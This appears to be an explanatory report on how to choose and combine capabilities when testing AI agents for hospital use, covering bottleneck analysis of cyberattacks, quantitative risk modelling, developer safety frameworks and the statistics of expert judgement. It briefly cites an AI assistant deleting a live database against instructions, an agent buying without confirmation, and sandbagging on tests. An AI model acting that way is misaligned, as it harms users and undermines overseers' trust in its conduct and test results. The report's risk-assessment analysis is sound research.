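The newest models broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were not severe. But each model was tested on only 26 airline tasks, with five runs of each task, or 130 runs in total. Even with no severe violations in 130 independent runs, a model's true rate could be as high as 2.3%. Runs of the same task aren't really independent, so the uncertainty is even greater.

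### What is easy to write down

People often worry that expert-written criteria leave out skills that experts find hard to describe, such as noticing that a blood result looks odd.

NOHARM's method avoids some of this problem because professionals can rate an action without describing the skill behind it. For example, a pharmacist who can't explain why a potassium result looks wrong may still recognise "repeat the blood test" as essential when they see it on a list.

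OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company, which turns their feedback into marking criteria. Over two months in 2026, the share of ChatGPT's health responses in real use with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71%, which suggests that the improvement wasn't confined to tests. But OpenAI attributes its progress partly to more capable models, so it's unclear how much the physicians' criteria helped. Factual errors are also among the easiest problems to write down, and the 71% fall doesn't show whether ChatGPT left out less of what patients needed to know.

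Other results support the worry more directly. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Most test instructions include that context, but a ward nurse's request to "sort out her potassium" wouldn't. When Wu and colleagues tested clinical AI products by hand, the products scored lower than in automated tests wherever they could compare the two. The tests took place at slightly different times, which may explain some of the gap.

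Many failures in deployment are easy to describe, though. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Any engineer could have written "doesn't delete the live database" as a criterion. An agent might also pass such a test once and fail it the next day. A hospital should therefore run each test of an agent's most critical capabilities many times, changing the wording and leaving out some of the context that a busy nurse would forget to include.

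## Finding the capabilities that make deliberate harm easier

An agent's capability matters in an attack on a hospital if it removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped the attacker, so the people choosing tests need to know where attackers get stuck.

### Where a chain breaks

Suppose an attack has three steps, and attackers who reach each step succeed at the first 90% of the time, the second 80% and the third 10%. Their chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. An AI system that made success at the first step certain would raise this only to 0.08, but one that raised the success rate at the last step from 10% to 30% would triple it to 0.216. The last step is the bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of completing the attack.

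Perfecting a step that succeeds with probability *p* multiplies the chance of completing the attack by 1/*p*. That is a factor of 1.11 for the 90% step and 10 for the 10% step. An AI system could improve from 90% to 100% on a test of the easy step, which would look impressive, without making the attack much more likely to succeed.

The list of capabilities to test also needs revising whenever AI removes a bottleneck, because a different step then becomes the largest obstacle. If AI made the last step certain to succeed, for example, the whole attack would succeed 72% of the time, and the step with an 80% chance of success would become the new bottleneck.

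The calculation assumes that attackers get one try at each step. With ten independent tries, they would have a 65% chance of getting past the step that has a 10% chance of success per try. A hard step is a strong bottleneck only if failing at it takes time or money, or risks getting the attackers caught. An AI system that makes retries faster, less expensive or less risky could weaken the bottleneck without being any better at the step itself.

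### Bottlenecks by cost

Another way to find bottlenecks is to look at the resources each part of an attack requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They chose seven typical kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and other data on past incidents.

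Ten of Google's security experts then estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. They gave figures for each phase in working days and money. To keep the answers comparable, they all imagined the same attacker, a Google security expert of average skill working without AI. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources:

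| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling them remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing them | 2 | 3% |

The 10% threshold is low. If all seven phases cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The average attack had between two and three bottlenecks.

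An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, whereas its chance of success is the product of their probabilities. If preparing the tools were free, the average attack would cost about a third less, which is a much smaller change than tripling its chance of success. The saving could still matter a great deal if it brought an attack within reach of people who couldn't afford it before.

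A bigger problem is that the table shows where AI would save the most effort for a skilled attacker, who may need different help from a beginner. A phase near the bottom could be quick and cheap for a professional at Google but stop a beginner entirely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses probabilities partly because measuring costs means combining time, money and knowledge in one unit, though it acknowledges that costs may be a simpler measure of uplift.

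The study found a mismatch between what testers measured and where attackers spent their effort. Tests of AI hacking concentrated on exploiting flaws, which was a bottleneck in four of the 13 attacks, while researching the target was a bottleneck in seven. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that testers had neglected research on targets, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 challenges based on the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges about staying hidden but only 6% of those about exploiting flaws. That model is now far out of date, but testing it only on exploiting flaws would have missed what it did best.

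### What AI developers track

For every kind of severe harm, AI developers have to choose which capabilities matter, and the largest developers publish policies on this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has Tracked Categories, which can trigger safeguards, and Research Categories, which OpenAI is still studying. A capability qualifies for tracking only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This version dates from April 2025, but in May OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

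Requiring all five criteria keeps the list short but makes it easy to omit a capability that qualifies. If assessors judge each criterion correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a capability that meets all five has only a 59% chance of making the list.

The "measurable" criterion is the most questionable, because a capability can be dangerous before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI partly solves this by placing such capabilities in Research Categories while it develops tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five such categories, including nuclear and radiological dangers, AI systems that copy themselves, and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging deserves special attention because it could make the results for every tracked capability misleading. OpenAI deals with political persuasion under other policies.

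Choosing a category also leaves open which tests to use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the framework sets thresholds but includes almost no detail about the tests behind them. In practice, OpenAI combines tests with expert judgement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that, based on evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking ability, the framework's higher threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard because a test may not reveal everything a model can do.

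Google DeepMind (2025) organises its policy around critical capability levels, which it defines to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Its assessments include a systematic search for risks, an analysis of the model's capabilities, and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, tracked capability levels, in some areas.

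Anthropic has changed its approach the most. The first version of its policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it couldn't implement those safeguards in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has a long section on risk reports, including how Anthropic selects outside reviewers and what access they get. The policy had reached version 3.3 by late May.

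OpenAI's checklist is the easiest for an outsider to challenge, because a critic can name the criterion that OpenAI misjudged. Outside reviewers like Anthropic's could catch a danger that a checklist would miss because nobody at the company thought to assess it. It would make sense to combine the two by letting the reviewers add capabilities to the checklist.

### From a test score to a forecast of harm

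A developer that tracks hacking ability still needs to know how much danger a given score implies. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, set out a six-step method for estimating this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks.

The modellers start by choosing scenarios. They list combinations of attacker, target and attack types, then keep those that are realistic, have been common in the past, and seem likely to become more dangerous with AI. In their example, Murray and colleagues narrowed 560 combinations to nine.

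Next, they break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate:

**expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

The modellers represent the chance of success as its own chain of steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods by 14 objectives. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack, and they don't subdivide steps that nearly always succeed, because those aren't bottlenecks.

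The third step is to estimate all these quantities for a world without AI, mainly from past incidents. With the three-step chain above, 100 attackers who each make two attempts a year and cause $1 million of damage per success would do $14.4 million of harm annually.

The modellers then look for benchmarks to serve as indicators. A benchmark must be relevant, respected by researchers, and hard enough that current AI systems don't get nearly everything right. Its scoring must stay the same over time, and its tasks must be realistic and possible to rank by difficulty. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws.

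In the fifth step, experts use the IDEA procedure described earlier to estimate each quantity again, this time assuming that attackers have AI. The modellers pick about five benchmark tasks, from easy to hard. For each one, they ask what would happen if attackers had an AI system that succeeded more than nine times out of ten at every task up to that level but usually failed at anything harder. Experts should also consider what else such a system could probably do, because attacking a company is different from solving benchmark tasks.

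Finally, a computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across all the experts. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, so if that expert is pessimistic about everything, the whole calculation reflects it.

Under this formula, AI can increase expected harm without making the bottleneck step easier. Suppose it raises the chance of success at the last step from 10% to 30% and doubles the number of attackers. Expected harm rises sixfold, to $86.4 million. Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide the increase between the two changes, attributing ln 3 / ln 6, or 61%, to the easier step and 39% to the extra attackers. In their nine models, no single quantity consistently accounted for most of the change. A developer that tested only technical skill could therefore miss an AI system whose main effect was to lead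 more people to attempt an attack.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions. The results for two of the nine scenarios, in which the AI systems of the time appeared to reduce the risk, show why. The simulated experts' rationale was that attackers might waste time on unreliable AI tools. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages and accounted for part of the apparent reduction in risk.

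### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI's researchers first tried the "every task up to this one" question in the malware workshop mentioned earlier, a two-hour online session described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed without AI. They considered five Cybench tasks, the hardest of which took the fastest human team five and a half hours.

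The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI systems available at the time, and at 40–65% with one that could do everything on the benchmark. These figures come from very few people. Eleven of the 20 experts invited agreed to take part, but only seven answered every question. The researchers also excluded two people who had misread what they were estimating, which left five people's answers for the harder tasks.

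In the published answers, the two groups of experts described earlier disagreed more as the tasks got harder. After discussion, their averages were about one percentage point apart for the easiest task but 25 points apart for the fourth (58% and 33%). The experts therefore disagreed mainly about the more capable AI systems, the ones forecasters most need to know about.

The experts had only 15 minutes per task, including discussion, and had to guess at parts of the scenario, such as how good the victim's defences were. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Mixing up the order would be an easy way to check how much of the increase came from this pressure.

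### Expert time and the falsified estimates

The later study gave experts much more time, which made them harder to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine. For a single scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates (ten quantities at five levels of AI ability), give a range and reasons for each, and then review them after the discussion.

To save time, the modellers didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Perfecting one of these steps would multiply the attack's chance of success by at most 1.18, but the gains compound across steps. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 85% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is only 44%, and an AI system that perfected them all would more than double the attack's chance of success. The shortcut works best when a scenario has few easy steps and one obvious bottleneck.

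The experiment in which an expert caught three falsified estimates out of twelve also looks less reassuring on closer inspection. The expert knew in advance that some of the numbers might be false. The modellers had hidden two obstacles by raising one step's chance of success from 50% to 85% and another's from 70% to 90%. They had also created a false obstacle by lowering a third step's chance from 90% to 25%.

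The expert clearly rejected the invented obstacle, saying he didn't expect the step to be a significant blocker. But he called the other two estimates only "a little high", although together they would have made the attack look more than twice as likely to succeed. The published log covers only these three steps, so it doesn't show whether he also objected to genuine estimates. A reviewer looking for missing bottlenecks should treat even a mild "that seems high" as a reason to investigate.

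### When the indicator doesn't fit

Some benchmark tasks have little to do with the step an expert is estimating. In the pilot, one expert thought a task was difficult but of limited direct use to an attacker. Another gave a lower estimate for the third task than for the second because the third seemed more tedious than clever. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for manipulating people, so they used tests of technical skill for that too and assumed the two abilities would be related.

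Experts' answers can help reveal a poor indicator, because a benchmark score isn't much use for forecasting if their estimates of harm hardly change as the score rises. One of the nine experts gave identical estimates for one quantity at all five levels of ability. The expert may have been careless, but could also have thought the benchmark was irrelevant. Estimates tied to BountyBench rose more steeply than those tied to Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant, or its tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

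Even a relevant benchmark eventually runs out of harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% later the same year. Once an AI system solves every task, the method gives the same forecast for every better system. Harder benchmarks only postpone this problem, so experts should also say what they would expect from a system that can solve harder tasks than any in the benchmark.

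The question also rests on the assumption that AI systems master tasks in order of difficulty. Suppose a system can do tasks 1, 2 and 4 but not task 3. It belongs at level 4 if we go by the hardest task it can do, but at level 2 if we stop at its first failure. Level 4 is the cautious choice for a dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that different AI systems may pass the tasks in different orders, so fitting them to a single ranking of tasks is an approximation.

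Using several benchmarks for each step would be better, but the number of estimates grows quickly. One benchmark with five levels requires five estimates per quantity, while two require 25 to cover every combination of levels. For the ten quantities in the ransomware model, each expert would have to make 250 estimates per round. The modellers suggest combining several scores into one underlying measure of ability, but they haven't tried this yet.

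### Capabilities that rise together

As Jackson and colleagues warned, an AI system's abilities tend to rise together, and ignoring this can make a forecast much too low. Suppose an attack needs three new abilities, and forecasters give a future AI system a 30% chance of having each one. The chance of it having all three would be less than 3% if the abilities were independent, but 30% if they always appeared together.

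SaferAI's method deals with part of this problem. Benchmark scores feed into many steps, so a higher score can raise the estimates for all of them. Experts also estimate each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. But the models treat some other quantities as unrelated when they probably aren't. For example, if AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt it.

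The choice of which capability to test matters even when abilities are correlated. A test of almost any ability would then show that AI was improving, but an attack that needs every step isn't possible until the slowest ability to develop is good enough. Suppose an attack has three steps. If general ability predicts how well an AI system will do at the first two but not the last, a tester learns most by testing the last. If general ability predicts all three, one good general test may be enough, which leaves more time to look for abilities that don't follow the trend.

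It would also be worth asking experts to picture a whole AI system instead of one improved skill at a time. In the three-step chain, a system that raised the last step to 30% might also raise the other two to 95% and 90%. The attack would then succeed 26% of the time instead of 22%. This difference is modest, but it grows with the number of steps.

### Routes left out of the model

A bottleneck only protects people if attackers have to go through it. If a second, independent method of attack worked 5% of the time, someone who tried both would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.072) × (1 − 0.05), or about 12%. If AI raised the second method's success rate to 40%, the overall chance of success would be about 44%, even though the original bottleneck hadn't changed.

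*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its models don't include every route to harm. Risk modellers normally add a small probability to cover missing routes, but SaferAI's researchers set it to zero for simplicity. The chosen scenarios also favour attacks that have been common before. The researchers argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for a one-year forecast, but a list of capabilities to watch should cover a longer period.

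The researchers also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. This is a good way to find dangers worth studying, but the nine models therefore can't show how often AI would make no difference. The models also leave out how defenders would respond, for example by using AI themselves, so some of the estimates could be too high.

Breaking an attack into smaller steps can make this worse. An expert who estimates the overall chance of getting into a network may allow for routes they couldn't list, which they can't do when estimating the chance that a specific method works. But narrow questions make it easier to see why experts disagree. The organiser could ask a panel for the overall chance first, then for the chance of each step. If the step probabilities multiply to 7% but the same experts put the overall chance at 20%, they may be thinking of a route missing from the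 model, and the organiser should ask what it is.

### Two reports from GovAI

Two reports from GovAI start from how many people could carry out a harmful act, which avoids having to interpret benchmark scores. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) covers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It draws on past attacks and a model of attackers' ability, willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It identifies one main bottleneck, which is developing a rare and very powerful kind of exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

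The report concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to do this, the extra damage could plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. In a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed the capability was widely available. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

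*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) also starts from a change in what people can do. It considers a scenario in which AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task, and also has a significant effect in a study of the operational side of an attack. In that scenario, it estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

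The report equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Such an average can be misleading, because in almost every year nobody would die. An increase of half a percentage point gives 10,000 expected deaths only if the average epidemic kills about two million people. Past records would be little help in checking the estimate, since even at a yearly risk of 0.6% there would be a 94% chance of a decade without an epidemic.

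The worm report gives testers clearer guidance because it names one capability and argues that AI companies should test for it. The biological report's second condition shows why relying on one measurement is risky, since someone who succeeds in a laboratory may still fail elsewhere. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the biological report gave similar median estimates, but both reports stress how uncertain their figures are.

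Studies that measure what people can do with AI are more direct than benchmarks, but they take longer and cost more. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that each study applies to one AI system and soon goes out of date. A developer could use benchmarks to test every new system, and save these studies for the one or two capabilities that experts consider bottlenecks.

Experts can agree on a bottleneck without agreeing on what to do about it. Those in the worm survey disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

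## Whether the variables experts choose predict outcomes

Experts can widely agree on a thorough, carefully ranked list of capabilities that still fails to predict which agents will do harm. Testing this requires a record of outcomes, and few AI agents have done high-risk tasks long enough to have one. The best evidence comes from fields where outcomes are easier to collect, such as university admissions, medicine, lending and horse racing.

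### Adding variables up

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that a statistical formula usually predicts at least as well as an expert who has the same information. *On ignoring scientific evidence* (Hogarth, 2006) cites a review of 136 studies. Experts did better than the formula in a few of them, but not consistently in any type of task.

In theory, a formula based on an expert's past judgements may predict better than the expert because it applies the same knowledge without the lapses caused by tiredness or distraction. If so, the weight it gives each variable should matter. The psychologist Robyn Dawes tested this by using random weights, keeping only the direction of each variable, so that higher test scores, for example, still predicted better grades. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the random formulas did better than formulas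 based on people's judgements in three of five examples. Giving every variable the same weight worked better still.

An equal-weight model is a simple sum:

**score = s₁ × z₁ + s₂ × z₂ + … + sₖ × zₖ**

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations a case is above or below average on one variable. Each *s* is +1 if higher values of the variable predict a higher outcome, and −1 if they predict a lower one.

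*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the results of the five studies as correlations between predictions and outcomes. The last column is for regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past cases.

| What they were predicting | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
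| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights predicted better than the people in all five studies, and better than regression in three of the four that allow a comparison. Regression did best in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and only 11 variables. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten variables, too few students to estimate reliable regression weights. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before it predicts better than equal weights. By that rule, a hospital using regression to weight ten capabilities would need to know how much harm 150 to 200 agents had done.

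Exact weights matter less than they seem to because many different weightings put cases in nearly the same order. Suppose one variable deserves twice the weight of another, but an analyst reverses the weights. If the two variables are unrelated, the wrong score still has a correlation of 0.8 with the right one. The correlation is higher if the variables tend to rise together.

Dawes tried the method on marriage after a physician asked whether it could predict how well he got along with his wife. Dawes chose two variables, how often a couple made love and how often they argued, and subtracted the second from the first. A colleague had access to records from 42 couples. Only two of the 30 couples who described themselves as happy argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Later studies in Oregon and Texas found correlations of 0.40 and 0.81 between this score and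 happiness. Dawes had no special expertise in marriage, but he had picked sensible variables and got their directions right.

### When a simple sum misleads

Variables have to be on the same scale before anyone adds them. Suppose agents on average calculate 97% of doses correctly, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and recognise 60% of odd potassium results, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One agent scores 99% and 50%, and another scores 97% and 80%. Adding the raw percentages puts the second agent well ahead, because scores on odd results vary much more. If each score is instead measured in standard deviations from the average, the first agent leads with a total of 1.5 to the second's 1.

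A higher score on a variable must also always predict a better outcome, or always a worse one, whatever the other scores are. Skill at finding software flaws fails this condition because whether it helps or harms depends on who is using the agent. A hospital would need separate sums for accidents and misuse. Some other variables are best at a middle value. An agent that never questions an order is dangerous, but if it questions every order, staff will stop listening. Dawes suggests rescaling such variables, for example by scoring an agent on how close it comes to the ideal rate of questioning.

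The more serious problem for high-risk tasks is that a sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose an attack has three steps. One AI system always succeeds at two of them but always fails at the third, and another has a 65% chance at each step. The first has the higher total but can never complete the attack, while the second succeeds 27% of the time.

Dawes and Mark Gold showed that measurement error reduces this problem. A system that scores zero on a short test might still succeed occasionally, so noisy scores make the line between "can" and "can't" less sharp. A simple sum also worked well for the ellipses. It had a correlation of 0.97 with their values, even though the experimenters had calculated those values by multiplying features in pairs. But a high correlation across many ordinary cases can hide a large error in the few that matter most.

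Differences in harm also limit the use of equal weights. Hogarth describes the "take the best" rule, which compares two options on the most predictive variable and moves to the next only if they tie. It uses little of the available information, yet often predicts better than equal weights or regression. The rule works especially well when each variable matters more than all the less important ones put together. An agent's capabilities can easily meet this condition, because one fatal error does more damage than any number of badly written notes. For such an agent, a hospital would do better to estimate expected losses, or at least to compare agents on lethal errors first.

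Critics told Dawes that correlations ignore how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most decisions involve choosing the best of several options, so the important thing is to rank them correctly. That is a good answer for a hospital choosing between five agents, but a hospital deciding whether to use any agent needs to know how much harm the best one would do, which it can't learn from a ranking.

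### Who picked the variables

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing variables and bad at combining them. The five studies strongly support the claim about combining but hardly test the claim about choosing, because the judges didn't choose the variables. The psychiatric scores came from a standard questionnaire, and the researchers supplied the information about students. In the ellipse study, the variables were certain to be the right ones because the experimenters had used them to calculate the answers. None of the studies compared variables chosen by experts with variables chosen in some other way.

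Hillel Einhorn's study of cancer is better evidence that experts know what to look for. Expert doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each slide, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. But a statistical model that combined the ratings of individual features did predict survival. The model had the advantage of learning its weights from survival times, but it could predict survival only because the doctors had noticed features that mattered. Hogarth points out that there was no other way to measure those features.

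A hospital could apply this by asking pharmacists to rate separate aspects of each test run, such as whether the agent checked kidney function and whether it noticed an odd result. Their overall verdict on whether the run was "safe" may leave out much of what they saw.

Experts can also fail to make full use of a good variable they already have. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios they had requested to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 44 firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 48 correctly, and only nine officers did better than that. The comparison is a little unfair to the officers, though, because it is easier to find a single ratio that works once the results are known.

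Choosing variables can involve values as well as expertise. In the 1970s, officials and campaigners in Denver argued about which bullets the police should use. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. One bullet scored better than the existing one on both stopping an attacker and avoiding serious injury, and the city adopted it. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because every other bullet was worse overall than one of them. The division of labour was sensible, but the ratings were themselves expert judgements, so the case doesn't show that the chosen qualities predicted what happened when police used the bullets.

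### Five variables or forty

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers about why people fail to stick to their own rules, Slovic (1973) described an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers chose their own variables. They saw a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record. Each picked the five they would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), they then predicted the results of 40 past races with the names removed, once with each set of facts.

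Collins reports in *Additional information* that, on average, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time when they had five facts per horse, and expected to be right 19% of the time. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten facts and with 40, but they expected to be right 24% of the time with ten and more than 30% with 40. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

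Individual results varied. With more information, three handicappers got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. According to a part of the talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), the handicappers were also less consistent when they had more facts, changing their rankings more when they judged the same race twice.

This result is partly good news about selection, though it is often cited as a warning against using too many variables. The handicappers' first five choices held enough information to beat guessing, and nothing they added later helped on average. It is unclear whether the other 35 facts were useless or the handicappers couldn't combine them. Dawes's results make the second explanation plausible, and a formula might have predicted better from the same 40 facts. The experiment also didn't compare the handicappers'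 choices with five facts picked at random. Eight people judging 40 races made only 320 predictions at each level of information, so an improvement of two or three percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

The effect on confidence also appears in other fields. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which 32 psychologists read a man's case history in four parts and answered 25 questions about him after each part. By the end they were much more confident but hardly more accurate. Hospital staff who have tested their agent on sixty capabilities may likewise be more confident in their forecast than they were after testing ten, whether or not the extra fifty tests were informative.

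Useless variables can also damage a formula. In 1972, Dawes left open the question of when to stop adding variables to an equal-weight model. The answer depends on how closely each one is related to the outcome and to the others. If *k* variables have correlations *r* with the outcome, and an average correlation of *c* with each other, the correlation of their sum with the outcome is

**R = (sum of the r values) / √[k + k × (k − 1) × c]**

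Suppose three tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with an agent's safety record and 0.2 with each other. The sum of their scores then has a correlation of 0.44 with the safety record. Adding a fourth test that is unrelated to the safety record or the other tests lowers this to 0.39, and adding seven such tests instead of one lowers it to 0.27. If a fourth test is unrelated to the first three, it improves the sum only if its own correlation with the safety record is above 0.10. If it has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them, that correlation must be at least 0.21, because the test partly repeats what they already measure.

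This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to keep any capability that even one expert flags. In the invented example there, that rule produced about ten critical capabilities and 18 others. If all the scores were unrelated to each other and the critical ones were equally informative, adding up all 28 would give a correlation with safety 40% lower than adding up only the ten critical ones. The hospital can avoid this conflict by keeping two lists. It can test every capability an expert flags, since each test might reveal a lethal failure, but include only the best-supported ones in a combined score.

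Asking experts to name the best-supported capabilities may not be enough, because experts often misdescribe their own judgements, according to the Center for the Study of Intelligence. In one study, stock market analysts predicted price rises for 50 companies and then said how much weight they had given each piece of information. In at least eight studies of this kind, a formula derived from people's decisions described those decisions more accurately than the people themselves did. People tended to exaggerate the role of minor factors and to rely on a few major ones more than they realised.

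An organiser could therefore give a pharmacist fifty test runs to judge, work out which features influenced the verdicts, and compare them with the capabilities the pharmacist had listed. A feature that influenced the verdicts but isn't on the list may be a skill that experts find hard to put into words. The organiser would still need to check it against outcomes, because irrelevant features can also influence an expert's verdicts.

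### Signs that sound right

Some of the strongest evidence against trusting the variables experts choose comes from a drawing test. In the 1960s, many clinical psychologists asked patients to draw people and looked for signs of their personalities in the drawings. Loren and Jean Chapman asked psychologists which signs they found useful. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% said unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasised head was a sign of intelligence. Earlier studies had already found that these signs did not indicate those traits.

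The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired at random with statements about the people who supposedly drew them, so no feature of a drawing could predict its statements. The students still reported the same connections as the psychologists, including the one between eyes and suspicion. They seem to have made that connection because they imagined a suspicious person watching everyone closely. The Chapmans found similar results with inkblot tests. King and Koehler (2000) also used random pairings in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, to study why people still believe that handwriting reveals personality.

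Training doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing connections that aren't there. Watts and colleagues describe a follow-up with a personality questionnaire, in which researchers arranged ten descriptions of behaviour so that none was linked to any particular scale. Undergraduates saw connections for six of the ten, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine.

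Watts and colleagues explain such mistakes with a table of four kinds of case. People remember the cases in which the sign and the outcome occur together, and neglect the other three. Suppose a pharmacist believes that an agent's untidy notes are a sign that it will get doses wrong, and the hospital's records look like this:

| | Wrong dose | Right dose | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy note | 8 | 192 | 4% |
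| Tidy note | 32 | 768 | 4% |

The pharmacist may clearly remember eight dangerous orders with untidy notes, but orders with tidy notes have the same error rate, so untidiness doesn't help predict errors.

The Chapmans' results also suggest that experts may agree on a connection simply because it seems obvious. If 91% of a panel chose the same variable, a Delphi study would probably count that as a consensus, even if none of them had learned the connection from experience. An organiser could check for this by showing laypeople the same list. If the laypeople rank the capabilities just as the pharmacists do, the ranking may still be right, but the pharmacists' experience hasn't added much to it.

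A little expertise can make predictions worse. In *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) asked 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students in finance classes to forecast share prices and earnings for 31 companies. The students assigned probabilities to six ranges, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the median score for share prices was 1.15 for undergraduates and 1.20 for graduates. Someone who gave all six ranges the same probability would have scored 0.83.

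The graduates had taken more finance courses, and more of them had worked in finance. Their forecasts varied more from one company to the next. Yates and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the graduates were responding to signs that predicted nothing, though they couldn't rule out that the graduates had found useful signs and misused them. Share prices are hard to predict, and all the forecasts were for the same three months, so the study doesn't show that graduates in every field do worse. But training may mostly give people more misleading signs to rely on in a field where nobody gets reliable feedback, which is roughly the position of experts on AI agents now.

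### Expert ratings against the data

None of these studies directly tests whether a forecast improves when experts help choose its variables. One team tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, which involved using large surveys to predict what would happen in families' lives. Such surveys can have more variables than families, so a statistical model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns. The team hoped that human knowledge would help, and asked experts and laypeople how important different variables were to different outcomes.

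When the team kept only the variables that people had rated as important, its predictions got worse. When it kept all the variables and gave the ratings to the model as extra information, the predictions were marginally worse than those of models without ratings. The team thought other ways of using human knowledge might still work.

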